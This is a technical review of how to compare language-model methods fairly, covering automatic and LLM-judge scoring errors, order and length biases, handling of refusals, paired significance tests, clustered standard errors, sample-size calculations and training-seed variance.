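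Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested whether an automatic scorer's error rate differed between follow-up prompts, using six models and 180 questions about invented films, cities and scientists. The scorer combined fixed rules with a language model for unclear cases, and marked whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented subject. It had a high F1 for detecting such claims (0.916) on a balanced sample of 288 responses. But it wrongly flagged 1 of 38 acceptable responses under one prompt (2.6%) and 7 of 21 under another (33.3%). These counts are small, and a test across all six prompts could not rule out equal error rates.

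The stronger evidence comes from Crayton's direct check of the comparisons, in which another language model labelled the responses to the same 300 combinations of model and question under each of four prompts. The table shows the differences in the rate of unsupported claims, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Automatic scorer | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| User expresses confidence in the model's knowledge, against a neutral request to reconsider | +9.3 | +2.3 |
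| User also insists that the subject exists, against the neutral request | +11.3 | +7.0 |
| The same insistence, against an instruction to assume that it exists | −16.3 | −16.7 |

The scorer overstated the first difference by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8), and the remaining 2.3 points could easily be due to chance. The other two comparisons kept their direction, and the third hardly changed, so the scorer that was misleading for the first comparison was adequate for the third. The reference labels came from a language model rather than people, so it is unclear how close 2.3 points is to the true difference, although a second model's labels gave the same figure.

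It is tempting to correct the scores instead, by solving the equation for p:

p = (m − α) / (1 − α − β)

Crayton tried this correction on the second comparison, estimating the error rates from 48 responses per prompt. The difference fell from 11.3 to 3.2 points, but its interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7. The error rates were too uncertain for the correction to be useful, and labelling the compared responses directly gave a much more precise estimate.

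### Refusals and missing answers

String scorers treat refusals inconsistently. Exact match scores "I don't know" as 0, the same as a wrong answer. Containment scores "I can't confirm that it was Barack Obama" as 1 when the reference answer is "Barack Obama". Other measures exclude refusals, which is how KnowRL's accuracy could rise while its correct answers fell from nine to two.

The common benchmark run by Amatya and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. These are results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions:

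| Method | Refused | Correct | Wrong | Correct among answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 812 | 34 | 154 | 18.1 |
| FLAME | 851 | 32 | 117 | 21.5 |
| FactGRPO | 414 | 52 | 534 | 8.9 |
| FAITH | 0 | 49 | 951 | 4.9 |

FLAME does best in the last column, although it answered two fewer questions correctly than the base model. FactGRPO has the most correct answers, 18 more than the base model, but it also has 380 more wrong ones. It is better than the base model only if one thinks a wrong answer does less than about 5% as much harm as a correct one does good. Any single percentage has a judgment about that harm built in, but readers can make their own from the counts of correct, wrong and refused answers.

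Responses that make no factual claims raise the same problem. On the long-answer benchmark Alpaca-Fact, Amatya and colleagues gave such responses a precision of zero. FAITH, which mostly wrote one-word answers, scored 0.101. Excluding the responses without claims would raise its score to 0.781, well above the base model's 0.618.

Excluding responses in the wrong format is also risky. One of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's fine-tuned Qwen models scored 83.3 in mathematics, compared with 92.9 for its base model, but it omitted the requested answer line in 18.2% of responses, compared with 3.3% for the base. Among responses with the line, the fine-tuned model scored 95.8 and the base 96.0, which suggests that much of the gap came from formatting. However, models may omit the line more often on questions they find hard, and excluding those responses would then favour the fine-tuned model. Both scores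 are worth reporting, along with the share of responses without the line.

### Score once, then read the disagreements

The first remedy is to run a single version of the scoring code on every method's saved responses. If the code needs a repair, every method's responses have to be rescored with the repaired version, because fixing the patterns only for the new method would create another false gain. Hugging Face noticed the fault in its scorer through the Qwen models but re-evaluated every model on the leaderboard.

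Scoring both methods with the same code doesn't rule out a false gain, since the scorer that caused the 29.8-point lead was the same for both models. A person also has to read some of the responses, without knowing which method wrote them. An efficient way to choose them is to score every response with a strict rule and a lenient one, such as exact match and containment, and pick those where the two rules disagree.

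Suppose the strict rule gives the old method 50.0% and the new method 56.0% on 1,000 questions. The lenient rule accepts another 80 responses from the old method and 20 from the new one. Someone reads these 100 responses and finds that 70 of the 80 and 15 of the 20 are correct. The corrected scores are 57.0% and 57.5%, so the gain shrinks from 6.0 points to 0.5.

This calculation assumes that the two rules are right whenever they agree, but both would wrongly reject "the 44th US president" as an answer to the Obama question. Checking a random sample of the cases where they agree tests the assumption, provided the sample includes enough responses from each method. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates, when the rates are around 20–30%, takes about 292 responses that deserve a negative label for each prompt.

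The disagreements can't be used to estimate the scorer's overall accuracy, because they are the hard cases. In a sample that Crayton deliberately filled with difficult responses, the same scorer's F1 was 0.669 instead of 0.916.

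## What changes when a language model does the scoring?

A language model used for scoring, called an LLM judge, can usually recognise "the 44th US president" as a correct answer when the reference says "Barack Obama", which a string-matching rule can't do. It can also assess summaries and long explanations that have no single correct wording. But LLM judges make errors of their own, some of which depend on things unrelated to quality, such as which answer comes first in the prompt.

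Judging takes two main forms. In reference grading, the judge sees a question, the reference answer and one response, and marks the response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two methods' answers to the same question and chooses the better one. A method's score is its win rate, the share of questions it wins. Pairwise judging is common when there is no reference answer, so the judge's preferences are less constrained.

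| What to hold fixed | Reference grading | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | One model and version for every method | The same |
| Prompt | Rules for partial answers and refusals, order of the score options | Criteria, rule on ties, position of any source text |
| Answer order | Does not apply | Every pair in both orders |
| Material shown | The same reference answers | The same source text, and both systems' working or neither's |
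| Session | All methods over the same period | The same |
| Repeats | Equal number per response | Equal number per order |

The table includes the order of the score options because position may also affect single-answer grading. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rearranging the options so that each score appears equally often in each position.

### A system that beat itself

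Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, tested pairwise judging by running LightRAG, a graph retrieval system, twice on the same questions and having a judge compare the two sets of answers. Both sets came from the same system, so neither should have won more often. But the answers placed first won more often, and the two win rates differed by over 30%.

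Length had an even larger effect. The answers averaged about 200 tokens, and after a correction for order, an extra 25 tokens could produce a win-rate gap of over 50%. A longer answer may contain more useful information, but Zeng and colleagues also saw that adding meaningless tokens could improve an answer's chances of winning.

When GPT-4o-mini compared two sets of LightRAG answers, it gave 90% of the wins to the set that was both longer and shown first. Four other judges, from the Gemini, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, also preferred one set to the other.

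The third problem was that results varied between runs. Zeng and colleagues compared plain retrieval with another graph system, FastGraphRAG, five times on the same questions, after correcting for order and length. Each system won two trials, and one was a tie.

Their procedure has a correction for each problem:

- For order, the judge scores each pair of answers in both orders, and each answer gets its average score.
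- For length, the system with the shorter answer writes it again with the longer answer's length as a target. If the lengths still differ by more than 10 words after several attempts, a model adds text that is not supposed to change the meaning. The researchers discard the 15% of pairs that still don't match.
- For run-to-run variation, the judge scores each order twice, and the whole evaluation runs 25 times. The result is the median win rate and its spread.

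This comes to 100 judgments per question for each pair of methods. With the corrections in place, LightRAG tied with itself, as it should.

Zeng and colleagues then returned to the comparison of LightRAG with plain retrieval. The older procedure always put LightRAG's answer first, and that answer was usually longer. LightRAG won by 72% to 28% under that procedure, but plain retrieval was slightly ahead under the new one.

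The reversal is good evidence that the 72% was unreliable, but it doesn't show how much of the lead came from each bias. The new procedure also allows ties, asks for scores from 0 to 5 instead of a choice, and replaces the criterion "diversity" with "relevance". The main results also use a new set of questions. Adding the corrections one at a time, starting with the order swap, would have separated their effects.

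Allowing ties also makes the win rates hard to compare with older ones. On a collection of agriculture textbooks, LightRAG's win rate over plain retrieval was 39%, compared with a published figure of about two thirds. But if a fifth of the questions are ties, two equally good methods each win only 40%. Subtracting one method's win rate from the other's gives a better comparison. Averaged over three collections, LightRAG trailed FastGraphRAG by 21 points and Microsoft's GraphRAG by 11 on this measure, while every other gap among the four systems was below 8.

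### Does aligning the lengths make the comparison fair?

Length alignment changes the answers being compared, unlike the order swap. If plain retrieval normally writes 150 words and LightRAG 200, the judge is given a 200-word answer that plain retrieval would not normally have written. The comparison then measures which system is better at the longer system's usual length. That is reasonable to measure, but users would get the original answers.

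The adjustment also works only by lengthening the shorter answer, which gives that system a chance to include more of what it retrieved, or may pad a good short answer. The 15% of pairs that can't be aligned are unlikely to be a random sample, since they probably include many questions on which the systems naturally write very different amounts.

An alternative is to give every system the same length limit from the start. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, using four models that summarised 200 Guardian science articles. In the models' first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. The researchers then limited each summary to about 10% of the article's length, using a program that counted the words and sent the summary back for revision until it complied. The average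 gap in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about 1, and the longer summary won only 57% of the time.

Having every system write to the same target length treats them more evenly, but it still changes some systems' output more than others'. Only 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's first drafts were within 10% of the target length, compared with 60% of GPT-OSS-120b's, so GLM's summaries needed revision far more often.

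Publishing win rates for both the original and the length-matched answers lets readers see whether a lead depends on length. Neither win rate is the only correct one, and readers can decide whether they want longer answers.

### What swapping the order can and can't fix

Judges differ in how much order affects them and in which position they favour. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 17 of 29. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a set of summaries, GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position, choosing it in both orders for 273 pairs and the first for only 27. For Claude-Haiku-4.5, the counts were 794 and 1.

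The layout of the prompt may be part of the explanation. Zarei and colleagues showed each judge 1,200 pairs of length-matched summaries in both orders. They did this once with the article before the summaries and once with it after them. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which the judge chose the same position in both orders, so that swapping the summaries changed the winner.

| Judge | Article before: chose first | Article before: chose second | Article after: chose first | Article after: chose second |
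|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Moving the article switched DeepSeek's preference from the first position to the second. A correction measured with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another, so it is safer to run both orders every time.

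Averaging over both orders removes the advantage of the better position, but it also makes real differences look smaller. Suppose the judge decides a share b of the pairs by position alone and the rest by quality, and that one method wins a share w of the pairs decided by quality. Its average win rate is

(1 − b)w + b/2

With w = 0.7 and b = 0.5, this gives 0.6, so the method's margin over an even split falls from 20 points to 10.

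Letting the judge declare a tie did not by itself reliably reduce inconsistency. Zarei and colleagues counted a pair as inconsistent if the verdict changed with the order, including changes between a winner and a tie. Offering a tie increased inconsistency in six of the eight cases. With the article first, DeepSeek's inconsistency rose from 53% to 70%, although it declared a tie on only one of the 1,200 pairs.

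In a more elaborate procedure, the judges first wrote an analysis of the summaries on one criterion, such as fluency, and then compared them with the option of declaring a tie. This reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65% compared with judging by criterion without the analysis or the tie option. But much of the consistency came from ties. The judges declared a tie in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons, and chose the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29%. There were no human ratings, so it is unclear whether people would also have called the tied summaries equal.

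### Are newer judges less sensitive to order?

Han and colleagues repeated their comparison of plain and graph retrieval on summaries, using GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 as judges. The judges chose the better summary for comprehensiveness (covering the details requested in the question) and for diversity (giving a broad view). The table shows the percentage of comparisons won by graph retrieval's local search, which looks up entities related to the question.

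| Summaries and criterion | GPT-4o: graph first | GPT-4o: graph second | GPT-4o: average | GPT-5.4: graph first | GPT-5.4: graph second | GPT-5.4: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings, comprehensiveness | 97 | 12 | 54 | 44 | 12 | 28 |
| Meetings, diversity | 91 | 82 | 87 | 62 | 38 | 50 |
| Stories, comprehensiveness | 62 | 26 | 44 | 47 | 23 | 35 |
| Stories, diversity | 63 | 55 | 59 | 56 | 44 | 50 |

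The published averages agree with the results for each order, but the paper's main text and appendix swap the labels for the two orders. The table uses the appendix's labels, which fit the paper's statement that GPT-4o often favours the first summary. If the main text's labels are correct instead, the favoured position would change, but the averages and the size of the order effect would not.

In the first row, someone who used GPT-4o and only one order would have reported that graph retrieval won or lost by a wide margin, depending on the order.

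Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 reduces the order effect without eliminating it, which is true for comprehensiveness but not for diversity. On the meeting summaries, the gap between the two orders fell from 85 points to 32 for comprehensiveness but rose from 9 to 24 for diversity. The same pattern held on the stories and in the tests of global search, which uses summaries of whole communities in the graph. On diversity, GPT-5.4 favored neither local search nor plain retrieval overall, but the summary shown first won 62% of the meeting comparisons and 56% of the story comparisons.

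*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared judges by type instead of age, and found that reasoning and frontier models generally had less position bias than small, cheap ones. It showed every pair in both orders and measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. The distance ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. The prediction was that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all be below 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro was, at 3.8. That was still more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a newer judge isn't always less sensitive to order.

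One of the winners in Han and colleagues' comparison depended on the judge, even after averaging over both orders. Graph retrieval won 54% of the meeting comparisons on comprehensiveness with GPT-4o as the judge, but only 28% with GPT-5.4. Swapping the order doesn't show which judge is right.

### Judging its own family

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to give higher scores to text that it or a related model wrote. It confounds a comparison only if it helps one method more than the other. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers for every system, so any self-preference applied to all of them. The risk is greater when the new method's reader comes from the judge's model family and the baseline's doesn't, or when only one of the methods was trained on text from that family.

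A judge may give its own model family a high win rate because it is biased towards that family's answers or because those answers are better. Comparing its verdicts with other judges' verdicts on the same answers is a fairer test of self-preference. Zarei and colleagues could make this comparison because they used GPT-OSS-120b as both a summariser and a judge. Overall, it did not favour its own summaries more than the other judges did. Earlier, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had found that models recognise and favour their own output.

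The new result is weak evidence against judges favoring answers from their own model family, because two of the three other judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, also came from OpenAI. If all three OpenAI judges gave higher scores to OpenAI's style, comparing them with one another would partly hide that bias. Using a judge from a family that wrote none of the answers avoids this problem.

### When the judge changes

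Many judges are hosted models, which their providers can update or withdraw. When Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME, one of the five factuality methods, the preview version of GPT-4 that the original paper had used as a judge was no longer available, so they used GPT-4 Turbo. FLAME's win rate against standard training on helpfulness was 37.7%, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. They had also replaced the reward models and trained only once, so they could not tell how much of the 13.5-point drop came from the judge.

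A change in the judge can also affect training. KnowRL's reward depends on a hosted judge, so a team that runs the same code a year later may train towards a different reward.

Even without an update, scores from separate sessions can differ. Amatya and colleagues scored one model twice on 64 prompts, and the scores differed by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 5.0. Their first estimate of FactAlign's gain over its base model, 2.7 points, came from separate sessions and fell within that interval. They then scored both models on 190 prompts in one judge session, with the same search results available. The gain was again 2.7 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 4.2, which excludes zero.

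A published score from an old judging session is therefore a poor baseline for a new method. Judging the baseline's saved answers again, alongside the new method's, is better. A provider can't withdraw an open-weight judge that researchers run themselves, but its verdicts can still vary between runs.

### Second judges and human checks

A second judge is most useful when the lead is small, or when the first judge is related to one of the models being compared or helped to train one of the methods. Amatya and colleagues regraded their short answers with GPT-OSS-120b instead of GPT-4o. This changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, but FactGRPO still scored far below the base model, by 17.2 points instead of 18.5. FactAlign's lead over the base model, which had not been significant, shrank from 1.9 points to 0.3.

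Judges can agree and still be wrong because they share a bias, as when five judges all found LightRAG better than itself. They can also agree on a ranking while disagreeing about individual answers. Zarei and colleagues' four judges ranked the summarisers in broadly similar ways, but their agreement on individual comparisons was only fair to moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.29 to 0.52). A judge that does well on one benchmark may not do well on another. In *Reliability without Validity*, 11 of 21 judges moved by four or more places in the ranking across three benchmarks.

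A comparison needs human checks when LLM judges disagree about the winner, as GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did, or when the claim is that people would find the answers better. In specialist subjects, experts need to do the checking. Zarei and colleagues cite work by Szymanski and colleagues (2025) in which LLM judges agreed with experts only about two thirds of the time.

The sample can be small if it targets the errors that matter. Amatya and colleagues used an automatic checker that labels each claim in a long answer as supported or unsupported by web search results. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims from six models without seeing the checker's labels. Where the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the checker's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. The checker was therefore too strict, which would disadvantage a method if more of its true claims were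 hard to verify.

Even the two human annotators gave the same support label to only 78% of the claims, so a model judge can't be expected to match every human label. *DIAL* (2026) corrects several model judges' verdicts for answer order, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to estimate which answers people prefer.

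## How large must a difference be before it counts?

Even in a perfectly matched comparison, one of two equally good methods will usually score higher by chance, so a researcher has to work out how large a difference could arise by chance alone.

### Questions drawn and answers generated

Luck enters in two ways. A benchmark's questions are a sample of the ones its makers could have written, and a different sample might have suited the other method better. A model may also answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two by writing the score on question i as

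s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the average score the model would get over many attempts at the question, and ε_i is the luck of a single attempt. The variance of the scores splits in the same way:

Var(s) = Var(x) + average Var(ε)

With n independent questions, the standard error of the average score is √(Var(s) / n).

Suppose x, the model's chance of answering a question correctly, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Then Var(x) is 1/12 and the average variance of ε, the noise from generation, is 1/6, so generation accounts for two thirds of the total variance. Averaging K answers per question divides the generation part by K. Four answers per question halve the total variance, but no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it, because the questions stay the same. For the same reason, 500 questions answered ten times each don't count as 5,000 independent questions.

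### Why shared questions allow a sharper test

If two methods answer the same questions, a hard question usually hurts both. Subtracting their scores question by question cancels much of this shared difficulty. Let a_i and b_i be the scores of methods A and B on question i, and let d_i = a_i − b_i be the paired difference. The average of the d_i is the difference between the two benchmark scores, and its standard error is

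SE = √(Var(d) / n), where Var(d) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive when the methods tend to succeed on the same questions. Treating the two scores as independent drops this term and overstates the uncertainty in their difference.

When answers are simply right or wrong, d is 1 on questions that only A gets right, −1 on questions that only B gets right, and 0 on the rest. If there are n_A questions of the first kind and n_B of the second, the variance becomes

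Var(d) = (n_A + n_B)/n − ((n_A − n_B)/n)²

### A worked example

Suppose two methods answer the same 500 questions once each, with these made-up results:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 276 | 30 |
| A wrong | 18 | 176 |

On a test of 500 items, method A scores 61.2% and method B scores 58.8%, a difference of 2.4 points. Exactly one of the methods is correct on 48 of the items. If d is A's score minus B's on each item, the variance of d is 48/500 − 0.024² = 0.0954, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.0954/500) = 0.0138, or about 1.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.3 to 5.1 points. Treating the two methods' scores as independent would give a standard error of 3.1 points and an interval from −3.7 to 8.5 points.

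McNemar's exact test uses only the 48 questions on which the methods disagree. If the methods were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, and the probability of A winning 30 or more would be 0.056. Counting equally lopsided results in B's favour doubles this to a p-value of 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A would need to win at least 32 of the 48 to get below that threshold.

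The comparison is therefore unsettled. The interval includes both no gain and a 5-point gain, so the result isn't evidence that the methods are equally good.

The same 2.4-point difference would have been convincing if A alone had been right on 14 questions and B alone on 2, since the p-value would then be 0.004. The two overall accuracies don't distinguish these cases, so the test requires the result for each question.

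The paired bootstrap estimates the interval by simulation. A program draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeps both methods' scores on each question together. It calculates the difference, repeats the draw thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For this example, the range is close to the one from the formula. Lee and colleagues used both the bootstrap and the exact test in their comparison of document assessment. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, but it is useful for measures with no simple formula.

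Different valid tests can put the same result on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared Gemma-7B with Llama-3-8B on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, where their scores differed by 0.46 points. An approximate version of McNemar's test gave p = 0.049, and the exact version gave p = 0.054. These values are too close to justify declaring a winner under one test and a tie under the other.

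### Repeated runs on small tests

A model's score on a short exam can vary widely with the random seed used for generation. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine maths models with 20 seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The variation was greatest on AIME 2024, where each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 points, and AMC 2023, where each of the 40 is worth 2.5.

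The upper value is probably not a standard deviation. If the answers within a run are independent, the standard deviation on 30 questions can't be much above √(0.25/30), or 9.1 percentage points. A figure caption in the same paper mentions only "variation" of up to 15%, which could be the gap between the best and worst seeds. Either way, a single run can't support a claimed gain of a few points. The recommendation is to average at least ten runs, which makes the standard deviation of the score about 3.2 times smaller than that of a single run.

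Averaging more runs doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited set of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with two models that each give the same answers on every run. On 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeated runs would show no variation, but each score has a standard error of 5 points from the choice of questions, so another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. The spread between seeds is enough to judge a difference only when the conclusion is limited to the questions in the test.

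The paired standard error in the worked example doesn't have this gap. Each d_i contains both the effect of the question and the luck of two generations, so a single run of each method is enough to estimate the combined uncertainty. Repeating the runs then makes the uncertainty smaller. Wang calculated the smallest difference that would reach p < 0.05 on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models with accuracy near 50%:

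| Analysis | One answer per problem | Averaged over many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging work well together because pairing cancels differences in question difficulty that affect both models, while averaging reduces the randomness of generation. Wang found, across more than 100,000 pairs of models, that this randomness usually caused most of the variation left after pairing, so averaging is often worth the extra compute.

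### When questions come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. But many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. If the questions came in groups of ten and a model always got the same result on all ten, 500 questions would provide only as much information as 50 independent ones.

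Clustered standard errors allow for this by adding up the deviations within each group before squaring them. For a paired comparison, the formula is

SE = (1/n) √[ Σ over groups (Σ within group (d_i − average d))² ]

If the differences within a group tend to go in the same direction, their sum is large, which makes the standard error large. Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for single scores on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary error of 0.44. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 maths questions in ten languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. Researchers therefore have to check whether clustering matters for each benchmark they use.

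Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect directly with GSM-Symbolic, a maths benchmark that generates many variants of each problem from a template. Every test had 100 problems, but they came from different numbers of templates:

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | 95% intervals that contained the true score, ignoring templates | The same, resampling whole templates |
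|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The last column shows results from a bootstrap that draws templates instead of single problems. It is a clear improvement, but ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ. The same approach did much worse on SWE-bench Verified. Only 53% of the intervals contained the true score when all 40 tasks came from two code repositories, and none did when they all came from one.

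Earlier results can provide an estimate of ρ, the correlation between scores on questions from the same source. If each source supplies m questions, the usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from a separate set of GSM-Symbolic questions, which gives a factor of 2.77 for ten variants per template. In the three rows with more than one variant per template, 93–98% of the corrected intervals contained the true score.

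Clustering can also make an interval too wide. MATH-500 covers several subjects and difficulty levels. Scores varied a lot when Qiu let the mix of these change from one sample to the next, but ordinary intervals were already wide enough when the mix stayed fixed. Clustering by subject therefore makes sense if the conclusion should extend to other subjects, but not if the benchmark is meant to represent only these subjects in these proportions.

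### Small samples and the normal approximation

The 1.96 in a 95% interval comes from the normal distribution, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies as an approximation for an average over many questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this approximation on small benchmarks by simulating data with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. Bootstrap intervals had the same problem.

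Intervals based on the standard error fail most obviously when a score is near 0% or 100%. A model that answers all 30 questions of an exam correctly has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that avoids this error, runs from 88.6% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single score. For a paired comparison on a small set, they recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two methods' answers.

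The main simulations favour the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the true accuracies came from the distribution that these methods assume. In tests with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. At 100 questions, the shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is also small compared with the effect that ignoring clusters can have. The choice of interval matters most for sets of a few dozen questions, or for scores near 0% or 100%.

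### How many questions does a comparison need?

A researcher can work out the required number of questions before running anything. It depends on the smallest true difference worth detecting, δ, on the variance of the paired differences, and on two error rates. The usual choices are a 5% chance of a false alarm when the methods are equal and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ, which is called 80% power. The formula is then

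n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d) / δ²

In the worked example, Var(d) was 0.0954. Detecting a true difference of 2.4 points with 80% power would take about 1,300 questions, so a test with 500 was likely to be inconclusive. Detecting a difference of 1.2 points would take four times as many questions.

In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, so Miller advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The calculation has a small arithmetic slip. It uses 1/9 as the variance of the differences, but its assumptions (scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between models) give 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 727. The example also leaves out generation luck, which would raise the number again, so 1,000 is still a sensible target.

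If the number of questions is fixed, more attempts per question can make smaller differences detectable. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. With that many questions and the corrected variance, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 12.9 points to 6.8. Unlimited attempts would only lower it to 5.7.

Standard calculators can mislead because many of them assume two separate groups of questions. Kotawala considered two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between their answers. The correct number of questions for this comparison is 1,028, but three of five common formulas and tools give 515 if the user takes the number they report for one group and applies the textbook adjustment for pairing. That adjustment is correct only when it starts from the combined variance of both models.

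Kotawala also used the formula to check whether benchmarks on public leaderboards were large enough to detect the displayed gaps between models with 80% power. Eleven of 40 model pairs on one leaderboard failed this test, as did 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. The test is stricter than p < 0.05 because it requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. Treating MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as clusters raised the number of failing pairs from 4 to 6, although Qiu's results suggest that clustering is appropriate only if the ranking is meant to hold for other subjects too.

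### Testing many methods at once

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) considers four equally good models, which give six pairs to test. If the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. They are not independent, because they share models and questions, and in simulation the chance was about 19%.

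The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple tests, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method controls the same risk and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose three new methods beat a baseline with p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04. Each would be significant if tested alone. Under Holm's method, 0.01 passes because it is below 0.05/3 (about 0.0167), but 0.03 fails because it is above 0.05/2 (0.025), so only the first result remains significant.

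The number of tests should include unpublished ones. A team that tries 20 useless variants on the test questions has up to a 64% chance that at least one looks significantly different from the baseline.

### Which benchmarks separate methods well

Researchers often choose training data or methods by testing small models and hope the ranking will hold for large ones. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) asked which benchmarks are reliable enough for this. They defined a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few training checkpoints, again divided by the average.

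For example, if models score between 40 and 50 with an average of 45, the signal is 10/45 = 0.22. If a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 0.9 points across its last checkpoints, the noise is 0.9/45 = 0.02, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.22/0.02 = 11.

One test of the signal-to-noise ratio used models trained on 25 different text collections and checked how often small models ranked two collections in the same order as models with a billion parameters. Neither signal (the spread between models' scores) nor noise (the variation in a model's score between checkpoints) predicted this agreement by itself, but their ratio explained about 63% of the variation in agreement between benchmarks. HellaSwag had little noise, but the models' scores were also close together. ARC-Challenge spread the models out more but was noisier, and the score of one model with a billion parameters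 ranged over 1.7 points within its last 30 checkpoints. A benchmark with steady scores can therefore still be a poor one for choosing between methods.

### Would another training run give the same result?

When the method is a way of training a model, the random seed used in training is a third source of chance. Retraining with another seed changes the order of the data and often the starting values of some weights, so the new model may score differently. Testing one trained model many times or on more questions doesn't measure this variation.

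| Design | Source of chance it measures |
|---|---|
| Spread between repeated tests of one trained model | Generation |
| Paired test of two trained models on the same questions | Questions and generation |
| Spread between several training runs of one method | Training, plus any generation luck left in each score |

A paired test on one model from each method can show that the two models differ, but not that the methods do. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and, on one set of factual questions, found significant differences more often than chance would explain. Such differences were less common on HellaSwag than on the factual questions.

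Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one Greek reasoning model three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than almost every effect they had been interpreting, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already drafted. The lowest-scoring model also left out the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so part of its lower score may reflect formatting.

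The standard deviation of the scores from the three runs is 4.4 points. Detecting the largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take an estimated 11 training runs per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These run counts are rough because three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

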